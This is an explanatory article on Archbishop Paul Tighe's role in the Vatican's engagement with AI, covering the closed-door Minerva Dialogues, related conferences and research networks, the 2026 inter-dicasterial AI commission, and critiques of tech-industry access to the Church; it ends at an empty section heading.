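# Paul Tighe, the Minerva Dialogues and the Vatican's engagement with artificial intelligence

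## Who is Paul Tighe, and where does he fit in the Vatican's work on AI?

Paul Tighe is an Irish archbishop and moral theologian. He is secretary for culture in the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See. The Holy See, commonly called "the Vatican", is the central government of the Catholic Church. Since 2016 Tighe has been one of its main links with Silicon Valley technologists, especially through the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door meetings of technology leaders with Vatican officials, theologians and philosophers.

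Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University in California introduced Tighe as "one of the leading figures at the Vatican when it comes to AI" in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), a long interview with him for the *Journal of Moral Theology*. Green had already worked with Tighe on two projects, so this is a colleague's estimate. It is also a careful one, since nobody was in charge of the Vatican's work on AI. Several offices, including Tighe's, took up the subject separately.

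### From Dublin to the Curia

Tighe graduated in civil law from University College Dublin in 1979, studied philosophy and theology, and became a priest of the Archdiocese of Dublin in 1983. A year later he returned to Rome for postgraduate work in moral theology, the study of how people ought to act. From 1990 he taught the subject in Dublin, at Holy Cross College and the Mater Dei Institute of Education, where he specialised in bioethics and became head of theology in 2000.

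Tighe moved into communications in 2004, when he became director of the archdiocese's communications office. He reorganised the office, adding a section in 2005 to deal with governments and non-governmental organisations. Pope Benedict XVI brought him to Rome in November 2007 as secretary of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, the Vatican office then concerned with the media. In 2014 Pope Francis also made him secretary of a committee, led by the British politician Chris Patten, on reforming the Vatican's own media.

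In December 2015 Francis made Tighe a bishop and moved him to the Pontifical Council for Culture as adjunct secretary. The council was the Vatican's office for dialogue with contemporary culture. Tighe became its full secretary in October 2017. In June 2022 Francis's reform of the Curia (the Holy See's departments) merged the council into the new Dicastery for Culture and Education, where Tighe kept responsibility for culture.

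Most recently, on 21 November 2026, Pope Leo XIV gave Tighe the personal title of archbishop, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV hace arzobispo al vallisoletano García Macías* (2026), a Spanish news report on that day's Press Office bulletin. *Recent Appointments in the Roman Curia* (2026), on the reference site GCatholic, lists the promotion under the same date. The Holy See often grants this honour to secretaries of dicasteries. It gives Tighe no archdiocese to govern and no new powers in his office.

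### What a secretary can decide

A prefect heads a dicastery, and the secretary ranks second. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the secretary of another dicastery its "No. 2". Tighe shares that rank with Carlo Maria Polvani, whom Francis named secretary of the same dicastery in January 2025 (Holy See Press Office, *Rinunce e nomine*, 2025). The announcement doesn't mention a section, but GCatholic lists Tighe as secretary of the Section for Culture, so Polvani is presumably responsible for education.

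The rules for the Vatican's new AI commission, which Leo approved in May 2026, indicate roughly where a secretary's authority ends. Detroit Catholic's *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI* explains that under *Praedicate Evangelium*, the 2022 constitution of the Curia, the head of a dicastery may create a commission on matters that several departments share. The head of each member institution also chooses who sits on it. Both powers belong to a prefect. A secretary can propose and prepare, but he cannot commit his own dicastery on such a question, let alone the Holy See.

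Tighe can, however, bring people together. Most of the work he described to Green involved doing so: a conference with another dicastery, a one-day seminar with the German embassy to the Holy See on AI and human identity, and a network of scholars at Catholic universities, for which his office hoped to be "a kind of hub". He thought that the Church still had "an extraordinary convening power", and that some visitors from Silicon Valley came partly because the Vatican's strangeness fascinated them. This influence is real but hard to trace, because an official who arranges a conversation does not control what anyone does afterwards.

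### From the papal Twitter account to AI

Tighe came to AI through his work on the internet. He was secretary of the communications council when the papal Twitter account, @Pontifex, opened in December 2012. He told Green that one of the hardest parts of his digital work was persuading people in the Vatican to take it seriously. Colleagues tended to contrast the "digital" with the "real", as if what happened online mattered less. He attributed this more to their age, and was unsure that it amounted to resistance to technology. He also noted that newspapers and television had kept more of their importance in Italy than in some other countries.

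The same work took him to events where church officials seldom appeared. In 2016 he spoke at the Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. In March 2017 he joined a panel at South by Southwest, the technology and arts festival in Texas, where he called the Church a "recognisable brand". The press treated him as the Vatican's social media expert, but he told Green that people at these events were saying very clearly that AI and its impact were the next big thing to think about.

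Communications officials were hearing about AI from diplomats as well. They had traditionally represented the Vatican at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum on internet policy, and at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. Some of them also attended the first Minerva Dialogues, which Tighe credits with first raising AI seriously among people at the Vatican.

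That is his own reconstruction, made about five years later, and he had a part in most of what he describes. The dates fit it reasonably well. In November 2017, less than three weeks after Tighe became its secretary, the Council for Culture took its first formal look at AI, at a plenary assembly on the future of humanity. The council approached AI through anthropology, meaning the Church's account of what a human being is. Around the same time, some European business leaders with ethical worries about AI approached Pope Francis, who knew of the council's interest and asked Tighe to follow up. A papal request does not widen a secretary's formal authority, but it must have helped him inside the Curia.

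### The other Vatican bodies

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists who advise the Holy See, held a conference on big data in November 2015, before the first Minerva Dialogue. It held another on the power and limits of AI a year later, and a third on robotics, AI and humanity in May 2019. Tighe told Green that the academy's scientific members had pressed its chancellor, Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, to take up the subject, and that figures such as Stephen Hawking attended some of the discussions. He thought the academy had acted "very autonomously and correctly", but observed that, as a consultative body, it tends not to take on executive work. Its early conferences qualify his claim for the Dialogues, which may have been the first thing to catch the attention of Vatican administrators but began after the Vatican's scientists had started work on related questions.

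The best-known result came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, which had long dealt with abortion, euthanasia and genetic research before it broadened its field to robotics and AI. In February 2020 it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian ministry for innovation. The Call is a short voluntary pledge whose signatories endorse six principles for AI: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It has no means of enforcement, so its effect depends on how much a company minds being seen to break its word. The Call is separate from the Minerva Dialogues, though the two are easily confused because both bring the Vatican together with large technology companies. Tighe told Green that the Call was the academy's initiative, and claimed no part in it.

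The department closest to Tighe's was the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which handles questions of justice, peace, migration and the environment. People from one of its predecessors, the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, had become interested in AI through the first Dialogues. After the 2017 assembly, the Council for Culture decided to work with this dicastery, and in September 2019 the two held a conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age". The Congregation for Catholic Education encountered AI through the universities it dealt with. It has since merged with Tighe's old council, so two of the separate efforts he described are now in one dicastery.

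The Secretariat of State, which conducts the Holy See's foreign relations, also encountered AI on the agendas of UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the two internet bodies. This work has continued separately. In June 2026 a Vatican diplomat asked for a "rigorous assessment" of AI as an international scientific panel prepared to present its work, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for 'rigorous assessment' of AI*.

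Vatican City State, the small territory around St Peter's, has a separate administration from the Holy See's dicasteries. Its own AI guidelines took effect on 1 January 2025, and it has a five-member Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with officials from its legal, telecommunications and security offices. That commission deals with how the territory itself uses AI and is separate from the similarly named commission that Leo approved in 2026.

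### What Tighe asked for in 2021, and what came

"The Vatican is not the most coordinated administrative unit," Tighe told Green in mid-December 2021. He said that different people were doing different things and that discussion of AI lacked a clear focus. He hoped the Secretariat of State, which he called in many ways the central policy office of the Holy See, would bring them together and work with them on a consistent policy. He considered this a priority, and thought the policy could shape what the Vatican said at international meetings. He also thought it might soon be time to outline an eventual statement on AI, though he said he did not mean an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope.

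In May 2026 came the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and a coordinating body, the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Leo approved the commission on 3 May, and the Vatican published its founding text on 16 May as the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026). A rescript of this sort records a decision the pope has made in an audience. The commission's seven members are four dicasteries (Tighe's own and those responsible for human development, doctrine and communication) and three pontifical academies (for life, the sciences and the social sciences).

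Nearly every office that Tighe named in 2021 is a member of the Vatican's AI commission. The one major exception is the Secretariat of State, which Tighe had wanted to take the lead. It attends as an observer, along with the Secretariat for the Economy and the government of Vatican City State, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026), which relays a report by the news agency Rome Reports.

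The coordinator's task is also more limited than the one Tighe had in mind. The human development dicastery coordinates for one year, which the pope may renew; after that, the pope entrusts the job to one of the participating institutions, again for a year. Under the Holy See Press Office text, the coordinator helps the members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. The text gives the coordinator no authority over the other members and no mandate to settle a common position for international bodies. Seven institutions may talk more freely to an equal than to a superior, and rotation keeps any one of them from controlling the subject. But a one-year term makes it hard for a coordinator to build the consistent policy that Tighe asked for, and the diplomats who would have to present such a policy abroad are only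 observers.

The commission first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development reported in *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) that members presented their own work and broadly agreed that the commission should coordinate work inside the Holy See and serve as a point of reference for initiatives outside it. Possible first steps included guidelines on the use of AI within the Holy See and a map of existing initiatives. Almost four and a half years after Tighe's complaint, the Vatican still needed to find out what its own offices were doing. The report mentions the Rome Call as part of the background to the meeting. It also refers to a growing dialogue between the Church and the technology sector, but does not mention the Minerva Dialogues.

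By December the commission was meeting about once a month and planning a website. InfoVaticana quotes Cardinal Michael Czerny as saying "we are just getting started". He also said he hoped to propose guidelines for local Churches as well as the Curia.

Czerny probably still leads the commission, though the sources conflict. He founded it as prefect of the human development dicastery, but Sister Alessandra Smerilli succeeded him as prefect on 1 September 2026, under an appointment that the Holy See Press Office (2026) had announced in June. GCatholic dates her presidency of the commission from the same day. However, El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), a reprint of a Vatican News text of 20 November, calls Czerny the commission's president, as does Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*, published five days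 later. InfoVaticana calls him its coordinator in December, but also still calls him prefect, so it is weak evidence of his titles. The founding text gives the coordination to a dicastery and names no president. The Vatican News text carries more weight because it comes from the Holy See's own news service, and Czerny was plainly speaking for the commission in the autumn. GCatholic may simply have assumed that the presidency went with the prefecture.

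Tighe's place is even less certain. Culture and Education has a seat, and its prefect decides who fills it. Neither the founding text nor the dicastery's report on the first meeting names that person. It could be Tighe, who has the longest record on the subject, or Polvani, or someone junior to both. When the first year of coordination ends in 2027, Leo can renew it or hand the work to another member, possibly Tighe's dicastery.

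## What are the Minerva Dialogues, and what has Tighe done in them?

The Minerva Dialogues have no website, and most accounts of how they began come from participants, whereas the Vatican's AI commission has a public founding text. The dialogues are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a thirteenth-century church in central Rome. In 1633, Galileo appeared before a church tribunal in the convent beside it and renounced his belief that the Sun is at the centre of the universe.

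### Who approached whom

The Irish Times' profile of Tighe, *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the dialogues began. In 2016, at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, a group of technology executives approached Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, and asked how to contact the Vatican. One of them was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. A first meeting followed that year in the Dominicans' private library beside the church. "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming," Tighe recalled. The executives were interested in faith traditions generally, but Catholicism had a headquarters they could approach.

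Salobir was an obvious person to ask, since he worked on the ethics of technology and already knew Hoffman. A banker before he became a priest, he founded Optic, a research network on technology and ethics, in 2012. Crux's *Church's Silicon Valley envoy says questions, not answers, key* (2018) describes Optic as a Dominican foundation under the Holy See's patronage that later became independent. According to Cassini's Le Monde profile, *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape* (2018), a long breakfast with Hoffman in Palo Alto about three years before the Bay Area conference convinced Salobir that the ethics of technology was an urgent subject.

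That earlier acquaintance may explain why accounts differ on who invited whom. Tighe told Green that the Silicon Valley side "were the ones who did the inviting initially". Elias Wachtel wrote in The Atlantic in April 2026 that the Vatican invited the technologists, and that Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep in California. Both could be true if Hoffman's group asked for a contact and Salobir came back with an invitation. It is still odd that each side remembers the other approaching first. Tighe's version is more specific, though there is no evidence that he was at the conference where it happened.

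The accounts agree that Salobir made the connection. Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* (2024) calls him the founder of the Dialogues, and Wachtel calls him a co-founder. Tighe was not a founder, and in his interview with Green he credited Salobir, describing him as a bridge between the industry and the Vatican.

### From guest to organiser

Tighe was one of several Vatican officials at the first meeting. He remembers that the visitors were senior and were themselves surprised by how fast AI was developing. Over the following years he became what The Irish Times calls a "key interlocutor and co-ordinator" between the two sides, mostly, he says, because English is his first language. Francis gave him another reason to continue by asking him to follow up the approach from business leaders, which Tighe dates to about 2018. Tighe recalls the pope telling him to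 "try and develop these contacts and keep in touch".

Tighe's department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education, organised the 2023 gathering, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023). The bulletin does not name Tighe, but a year later Religion News Service placed him "among the organizers". The event, which began with a Dominican's private contacts, had thus become, at least in part, the work of a Vatican department. No published account explains who draws up the guest list or what role Salobir kept.

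Accounts also differ on where the meetings take place. Francis spoke in 2023 of participants gathering in Rome for their annual meeting. Brian Green, who has taken part, also said they meet in Rome, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* in July 2026. But Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026) paraphrases Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, as telling reporters that Tighe had attended Minerva talks in California for several years.

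McGuire or the reporter was probably using the name loosely. Tighe often travelled to Silicon Valley, where what The Irish Times calls a "parallel process" was under way at Santa Clara University. McGuire also recalled a two-day session with Tighe and Green, with one day for the AI company Anthropic and the other for companies including OpenAI and Google. Crux does not call that session a Minerva meeting. There may have been a smaller Minerva gathering in California, but the annual meeting is held in Rome.

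### How a session works

In the early sessions, participants discussed a set of shared texts, much like a reading group. Most were articles that the Silicon Valley side had picked because people with no technical background could follow them. Tighe told Green that the purpose was educational. The texts later became more sophisticated, but the format was much the same at the end of 2021.

The Vatican participants, quite a few of them academics, found useful ideas in Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and in scholasticism, the medieval tradition of philosophy to which he belonged. They then had to put those ideas into terms that technologists could understand. Tighe thought many of the best conversations happened away from the meeting table, where people tried out ideas they might not have raised in front of everyone.

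Hoffman gave The Atlantic a rare example of an exchange. The group was discussing whether AI could one day hand down criminal sentences, and he thought that, once the technical problems were solved, it might do so better than human judges. Someone on the Catholic side interrupted to ask, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" Hoffman had been treating the matter as one of performance, but if people do have such a right, even a more accurate machine would violate it. This seems to be the sort of difference Salobir means when he describes clergy and technologists as running on "two different operating systems".

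Hoffman has since recruited other executives, telling them that the Catholics don't try to convert anyone and often just ask questions. Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who has attended, gives a less flattering explanation of the dialogues' appeal. She has heard from technology leaders who use Catholicism as a stand-in for ordinary people's worries, because its views are closer to "normie" views than their colleagues' are.

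These recollections come from people who found the meetings worthwhile. Hoffman's story is good evidence that someone challenged him, but he doesn't say whether he changed his mind about sentencing or whether anyone at a company acted differently afterwards.

### Who attends

The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Religion News Service explains that the rule protects people who don't want to tie their companies to the Catholic "brand". Salobir had given Cassini a similar reason for being discreet about the meetings he arranged between Silicon Valley executives and Pope Francis, saying that debates have to take place quietly if they are to achieve anything.

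Hoffman's participation is the best documented, since he talks about the sessions himself. The Irish Times and The Atlantic both name Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, though The Atlantic adds that neither has spoken much about the sessions. Religion News Service lists Hoffman and Schmidt along with James Manyika, former head of the McKinsey Global Institute, Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis, and Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, a former Google executive in Europe. The same article names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk as visitors to Pope Francis, but does not say that they took part in the Dialogues.

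Four of the five people on the Religion News Service list also appear in Cassini's profile of Salobir, published six years earlier. Hoffman and D'Asaro Biondo sat on Optic's board, Manyika was a close contact, and Lévy had spoken at the same event as Salobir in Paris. The list is too short to prove much about the full membership, but it suggests that the early Dialogues drew on the contacts of one priest, Salobir, and therefore on people already inclined to talk to the Church.

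### What Francis told the participants in 2023

The best public evidence of what the Vatican wanted from the Dialogues is Pope Francis's (2023) *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, which he gave to that year's group in the Apostolic Palace on 27 March. He praised their commitment to "a serious and inclusive global discussion" of digital technology, one open to religious values. He thought AI and machine learning could contribute positively to the future of humanity, provided that the people developing them consistently acted ethically. He was pleased that agreement was emerging on values such as transparency, privacy and reliability. He also told the audience, which included business leaders, that he welcomed international organisations' efforts to regulate the technology.

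He first warned about inequality, which he said digital technologies appeared to have increased. He asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies accountable for the social and cultural effects of their products. He then warned his audience, which included some very successful people, about a false idea of meritocracy. If the rich believe they have earned everything they have and the poor are to blame for their poverty, they can excuse themselves from doing anything about it.

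Francis was also wary of handing social and economic decisions to algorithms. He said the data they process is often collected surreptitiously and may carry society's prejudices. His deeper objection was that a person's past behaviour should not be used to deny them the chance to change, which would hold even if the data were fairly collected and free of prejudice. An algorithm that predicts conduct from past conduct leaves little room for mercy or forgiveness. This objection is directly relevant to the sentencing question that Hoffman remembers, although neither source dates that discussion or links it to the speech.

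He asked the participants to take the intrinsic dignity of every man and woman as "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies", and he asked for the dialogue to be truly inclusive. He ended by retelling a story about the Tower of Babel in which the builders lamented every brick that fell but said nothing when a worker fell.

One passage closely resembles something Tighe had told Green fifteen months earlier. Tighe had said that inequality was about access to power as well as wealth, and then asked whether people still had a sense of "shared destiny". Francis made the same two points in the same order, and used the same phrase. Since Tighe's dicastery organised the meeting, his office may well have helped with the draft. But Tighe had been discussing Francis's own thought at the time, so he may have been repeating the pope.

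### Under Leo XIV

Leo, elected in May 2025, does not appear to have held a public audience for the Minerva participants. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Participants in the 'Borgo Laudato Si' Dialogues* (2026) records that on 19 June 2026 he received participants in the first "Borgo Dialogues", a separate series with a similar name held at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome.

The Minerva meetings have probably continued. The Irish Times reported in May 2026 that they had taken place every year since 2016, though there is no published list of dates to confirm this. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport retells Sullivan's account of a closed-door meeting on AI ethics that she attended at the Vatican in autumn 2025 with religious thinkers, academics and technology leaders. The description fits a Minerva session, and Sullivan is a known participant,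 but Newport does not name the meeting.

### The case for the Vatican as convener

Tighe argues that the Vatican is a good place for such meetings because it has no strong commercial interest in AI and is not trying to become a world power. "We do not have a horse in the race," he told Green. In his view, this makes it easier to offer a place where people from different fields feel free to have a new conversation. Speakers at his seminar with the German embassy had told him that they usually went to events full of people like themselves.

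He also thinks that trust takes time. He compared dialogue between science and faith to diplomacy, in which early meetings establish points of agreement so that harder subjects can come later. He said the Minerva conversations had reached that later stage and had begun to allow "a more frank and open critique" of each side's positions. In 2024 he told Religion News Service that the continuity of the meetings had created "a context of friendship".

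The Church has no commercial stake, which few other hosts could claim. But it has interests of its own, and wanting its guests to return gives it a reason to go easy on them. Wachtel points out that scandal and secularism have eroded the Church's moral authority, and that advising Silicon Valley is a chance to regain some of it. He adds that becoming too critical of AI could endanger the Church's relationship with the industry.

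Friendship has the same drawback. Tighe believes it can make hard criticism possible, but it can also make people reluctant to criticize. Cassini asked in 2018 whether Salobir had grown too close to his billionaire friends. Frédéric Louzeau, a priest at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris who had worked with Optic, called Salobir's optimism interesting but said it deserved to be questioned. Salobir would not tell Cassini who funded Optic. He said that people helped in a personal capacity and that he did not want anyone to think Optic's research depended on private interests, but keeping the names secret does little to reassure people about that.

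Outsiders cannot verify Tighe's claim that the talks have become franker, because there are no public minutes and no full list of participants. They have only his word and that of other participants. The Chatham House Rule would allow the organisers to publish a summary of the topics and main disagreements, as long as they attributed nothing to anyone. The theologian on the encyclical's launch panel writes in the Irish Examiner's *The story of Pope Leo’s ‘landmark’ text on AI technology* (2026) that the conversations are "productive", but offers this as a personal view.

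The secrecy does weaken another common objection, that technology companies use the Church to improve their reputations. A company gains little public credit from a meeting its executives won't discuss. The objection applies more to public events, such as the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, where Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker. Crux reports that some critics thought the invitation amounted to an award. Executives may still benefit privately from Minerva, by learning what the Vatican is likely to say about their industry and getting to know the people who will help write it.

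Access is therefore the more serious problem, and it extends beyond Minerva. In 2024 Salobir helped start a second closed-door forum with the French embassy to the Holy See. Members of his Human Technology Foundation include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm, according to *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026). In the spring of 2026, executives from Google, Amazon and Meta briefly met Leo and then spent several hours at the embassy with Salobir and a senior Vatican communications official. TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes this as part of a campaign to influence the Vatican before the encyclical. The executives had an obvious interest in what the pope was about to publish, but so did people whose jobs AI threatens, and most of them could not have arranged a similar visit.

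Named critics mostly address the Church's wider relationship with the industry. Michael Hanby, of the Catholic University of America, rejects the view that AI is merely a tool and worries that immersion in it will "dehumanize us". Newport found one of Sullivan's anecdotes about the 2025 meeting "chilling". A technology leader who was not Catholic had come to Mass there and told her that he wanted to stay in touch with what humans have always cared about. Newport took this as a sign that the industry had cast itself as priest and prophet. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, who favours the talks, told The Atlantic that companies might manipulate them, but he thinks the Church should stay and argue anyway. McGuire, who grew up in Ireland during the Troubles, makes the case more bluntly, saying that the companies "are building our future with or without us".

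That is a good reason to talk to the companies, but it doesn't answer a worry that Tighe himself raised. He told Green that however hard the organisers tried to include different voices, they risked hearing only from people with a certain education and vocabulary, and treating everyone else as "passive recipients of our largess". He asked how the Church could listen to those whose lives AI would affect "without having a say". Francis's description of the 2023 group supports his concern. It consisted of scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers, who met with curial officials, theologians and ethicists.

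## What else has Tighe built between the Vatican and the technologists, and what came of it?

Pope Francis asked Tighe around 2018 to develop his contacts in the technology world, and seems to have left the details to him. Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, remembers a more definite purpose, saying in VocabFire's *New Handbook Highlights Ways to Develop Tech Ethically* (2023), a copy of a Voice of America story, that Francis wanted Tighe to look into ethical concerns about technology. Tighe already had the Minerva Dialogues, but they were small and private. Over the next five years he helped set up a public conference, a seminar for policymakers, a research centre and a partnership with a Californian university.

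### The 2019 conference

"The Common Good in the Digital Age" ran in Rome from 26 to 28 September 2019. Tighe's council organised it with the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which announced it in *The Common Good in the Digital Age* (2019) as a seminar of experts. McGuire put the attendance at about 270. Lyman (2019) reported in *Here’s What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to the Vatican* that executives came from Facebook, Western Digital, Mozilla and Accenture. Tighe told Green that the Minerva conversations had made it possible to bring people like Reid Hoffman and Mitchell Baker, the chairwoman of Mozilla, to a public event at the Vatican.

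In his opening speech Tighe welcomed what he called "a turn to ethics" in Silicon Valley, where people had watched "bad actors" misuse well-meant inventions. Developers now promised AI that was "ethical by design" or "at the service of humanity", but they did not agree on what is good for human beings. He suggested the Church could offer natural moral law, the Catholic tradition of working out basic moral truths by reason. Baker was more cautious. According to Catholic News Service's *Digital barbarism?*, she said no set of guidelines would match anyone's tradition exactly, but people could find something general and build it into an organisation.

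Hoffman drew laughs by saying that he liked to invest in products that appeal to one or more of the seven deadly sins, and that LinkedIn's was greed. He also described a more serious problem, that technology companies compete ferociously and the first to develop a product tends to win the market. The joke was an old one, which Green traces to 2011. Green adds that in October 2021 Hoffman revised his position in an essay arguing that people's impulses towards vice also need active control. Green doesn't credit the conference with this change, and by 2021 anyone who had invested in social media had other reasons to reconsider.

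Gavin Corn, Facebook's director of cybersecurity, attended in a personal capacity and described a case in which agreement on the ethics had not been enough. Earlier that year a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had streamed his attack on a mosque live on Facebook. Everyone at the company agreed the video had to be removed, and fewer than 200 people had viewed it when Facebook took it down. In the next 24 hours the company blocked 1.5 million copies, but the video still spread.

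Francis received the participants on the second day and warned them of "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest". The conference does not seem to have produced a joint statement or any commitment from the companies.

### The seminar with the German embassy

Tighe's next event came out of conversations he had before December 2019 with Michael Koch, then Germany's ambassador to the Holy See. Keenan (2021), a Jesuit moral theologian who spoke at the event, recalls that they planned it for June 2020. The pandemic delayed it until 21 October 2021, when more than a hundred people, many of them ambassadors, journalists and Vatican officials, met in a Renaissance palace in Rome.

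Keenan thought Tighe had designed the day to make specialists understand one another's language. A neuroscientist, a philosopher and a theologian discussed what AI means for our idea of the human being, and a Google product manager moderated. A human rights lawyer, a social ethicist and an engineer then discussed rules. Alessandra Smerilli, who was interim secretary of the human development dicastery at the time, moderated that discussion.

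The neuroscientist was Christof Koch of the Allen Institute in Seattle. He argued that machines could in principle "do everything humans can but be nothing", since even an accurate simulation of a brain would not be conscious. His hosts welcomed this argument more than his forecast. O'Connell (2021) quotes him as saying that by mid-century intelligent autonomous agents would surround humanity and affect its future, "including whether we have any".

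Most of the panel said they were hopeful, partly because European regulators and engineers' associations were already working on standards. Keenan was less sure. He wondered whether the others trusted regulation too much, and whether their distinction between people and machines would last in everyday life. He imagined an AI running a student residence at Boston College in fifteen years' time, and the students protesting when the college switched it off.

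Tighe told Green that he had simply wanted to "put the question on the agenda" for people who make policy. The seminar did that for those who came, but neither Tighe nor Keenan mentions any policy that resulted from it.

### The Centre for Digital Culture

As the talks went on, Tighe decided that the Vatican needed expertise from well beyond Rome, so he founded the Centre for Digital Culture to find it, mainly in Catholic universities. By December 2021 its groups of scholars had been working for about two years without meeting in person. The pandemic had forced them online, which also made it easier to include people from Asia and Latin America.

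The centre's AI Research Group published *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* in December 2023. Tighe was not one of the book's authors, but he joined two of them, Noreen Herzfeld and John Slattery, in an interview with Munch for the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*. Herzfeld said they had built the book on Pope Francis's idea of encounter. She argued that a real encounter with another person requires empathy, which requires actually feeling something. She said that a computer can recognise an emotion and produce the right words, but that we call people who do only that sociopaths.

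The second half of the book covers work, education, war and other practical questions. Slattery's example was the workplace, where AI can take over exhausting tasks or help an employer squeeze more out of people. He said it is hard to decide how far employers should go without a firm idea of what human beings are. He also worried that teachers and soldiers might hand decisions to machines and notice only later what they had given up.

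### Santa Clara and the ITEC handbook

Tighe's other main partners are at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution in Silicon Valley. He met Brian Patrick Green there in April 2019, when Georgetown University brought Chinese and Western scholars together to discuss AI. Green directs technology ethics at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. McGuire studied engineering and computer science at Trinity College Dublin and worked as a technology executive before he became a priest. Many of his parishioners worked for big technology companies and, Tighe told The Irish Times, were anxious to reconcile their jobs with their faith.

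The partnership became the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture (ITEC). McGuire co-founded it in 2019, according to *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics* (Mares, 2026). But the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics (2023) announced its formation only in June 2023, along with its first product, a handbook for companies. Presumably the group worked for four years before going public.

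Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023) wrote the handbook, *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, for Santa Clara after the centre had interviewed and consulted many corporations. Santa Clara published it with the Vatican's support, but Gizmodo's *The Vatican Releases Its Own AI Ethics Handbook* attributed the book to the Holy See and its ethics to the pope. Tighe wrote an introductory note, in which he admits that the Vatican's involvement may surprise some people and attributes it to a series of "encounters", according to Catholic Sabah's *Keep humanity the focus of tech innovations, says new Vatican-approved ethics guide* (2023).

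Skeet and Green summarise the method's five stages in *5 Steps for Making Tech Ethics Work for Your Company*. Leaders first commit themselves, then assess the company's culture, set an ethical direction, build it into daily practice and put measures in place across the organisation. No company seems to have published an account of going through these stages, so the example that follows is invented.

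Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Its directors first agree to delay a release if it raises an ethical problem. They find out whether their engineers would feel safe reporting one, and adopt the principle that the software must treat applicants fairly. The engineers turn that principle into a test that compares how the software ranks equally qualified people from different groups. Finally, the firm repeats the test on every new version and gives someone the power to stop a sale.

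All of this is voluntary, and a company whose leaders won't take the first step has no reason to take the others. McGuire accepted that governments would need to impose "major guardrails", but he expected them to be slow. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Vatican Releases Its Own AI Ethics Handbook*, he presents the book as a way for companies to meet the necessary standards early. Voluntary standards may not satisfy Americans. When the centre and ITEC surveyed 3,000 adults, 83 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, according to the centre's *Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture*.

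### From the networks to *Antiqua et Nova*

Some of this work reached official Church teaching in January 2025 with *Antiqua et Nova*, a joint note by Tighe's dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department responsible for Catholic doctrine. Francis approved it on 14 January, and the two departments published it two weeks later.

Tighe described how the note came about in CBCEW's *Bishop Tighe*, a Vatican News interview on the website of the Catholic bishops of England and Wales. Several Vatican offices had been developing ideas about AI separately for about ten years, and the note was meant to bring those ideas together. ChatGPT had made this urgent. Teachers were asking what AI would do to education, and bishops on their regular visits to Rome wanted guidance. He stressed that the note was "not the final word".

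The note has 117 paragraphs. Its early chapters contrast AI with human intelligence, on the view that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. The later chapters cover responsibility, then particular subjects, including work, health care, education, deepfakes, surveillance, the environment, war and religion. The two dicasteries wrote the note especially for parents, teachers, priests and bishops, but hoped others would read it too. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note, points out that they were explaining what AI is and how people can use it well, rather than correcting a doctrinal error.

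The note has links to the earlier channels. The same commentary lists the papal speeches behind it, including Francis's addresses to the 2019 conference and to the Minerva participants in 2023. A footnote in the note cites about a hundred pages of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* on the theology of the human person. The citation shows only that the drafters knew the book and approved of it, but the note and the book reach the same conclusion about empathy.

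Tighe's own contribution to the note is harder to establish. He signed it with the two prefects and the secretary of the doctrine dicastery's doctrinal section. McGarry (2025), in *The financial heavyweight, the media guru and the abuse investigator*, calls him "one of the main movers" behind it, which is plausible given his record. But the note does not list its drafters, and nobody has said which parts, if any, he wrote.

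### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the invitation to Anthropic

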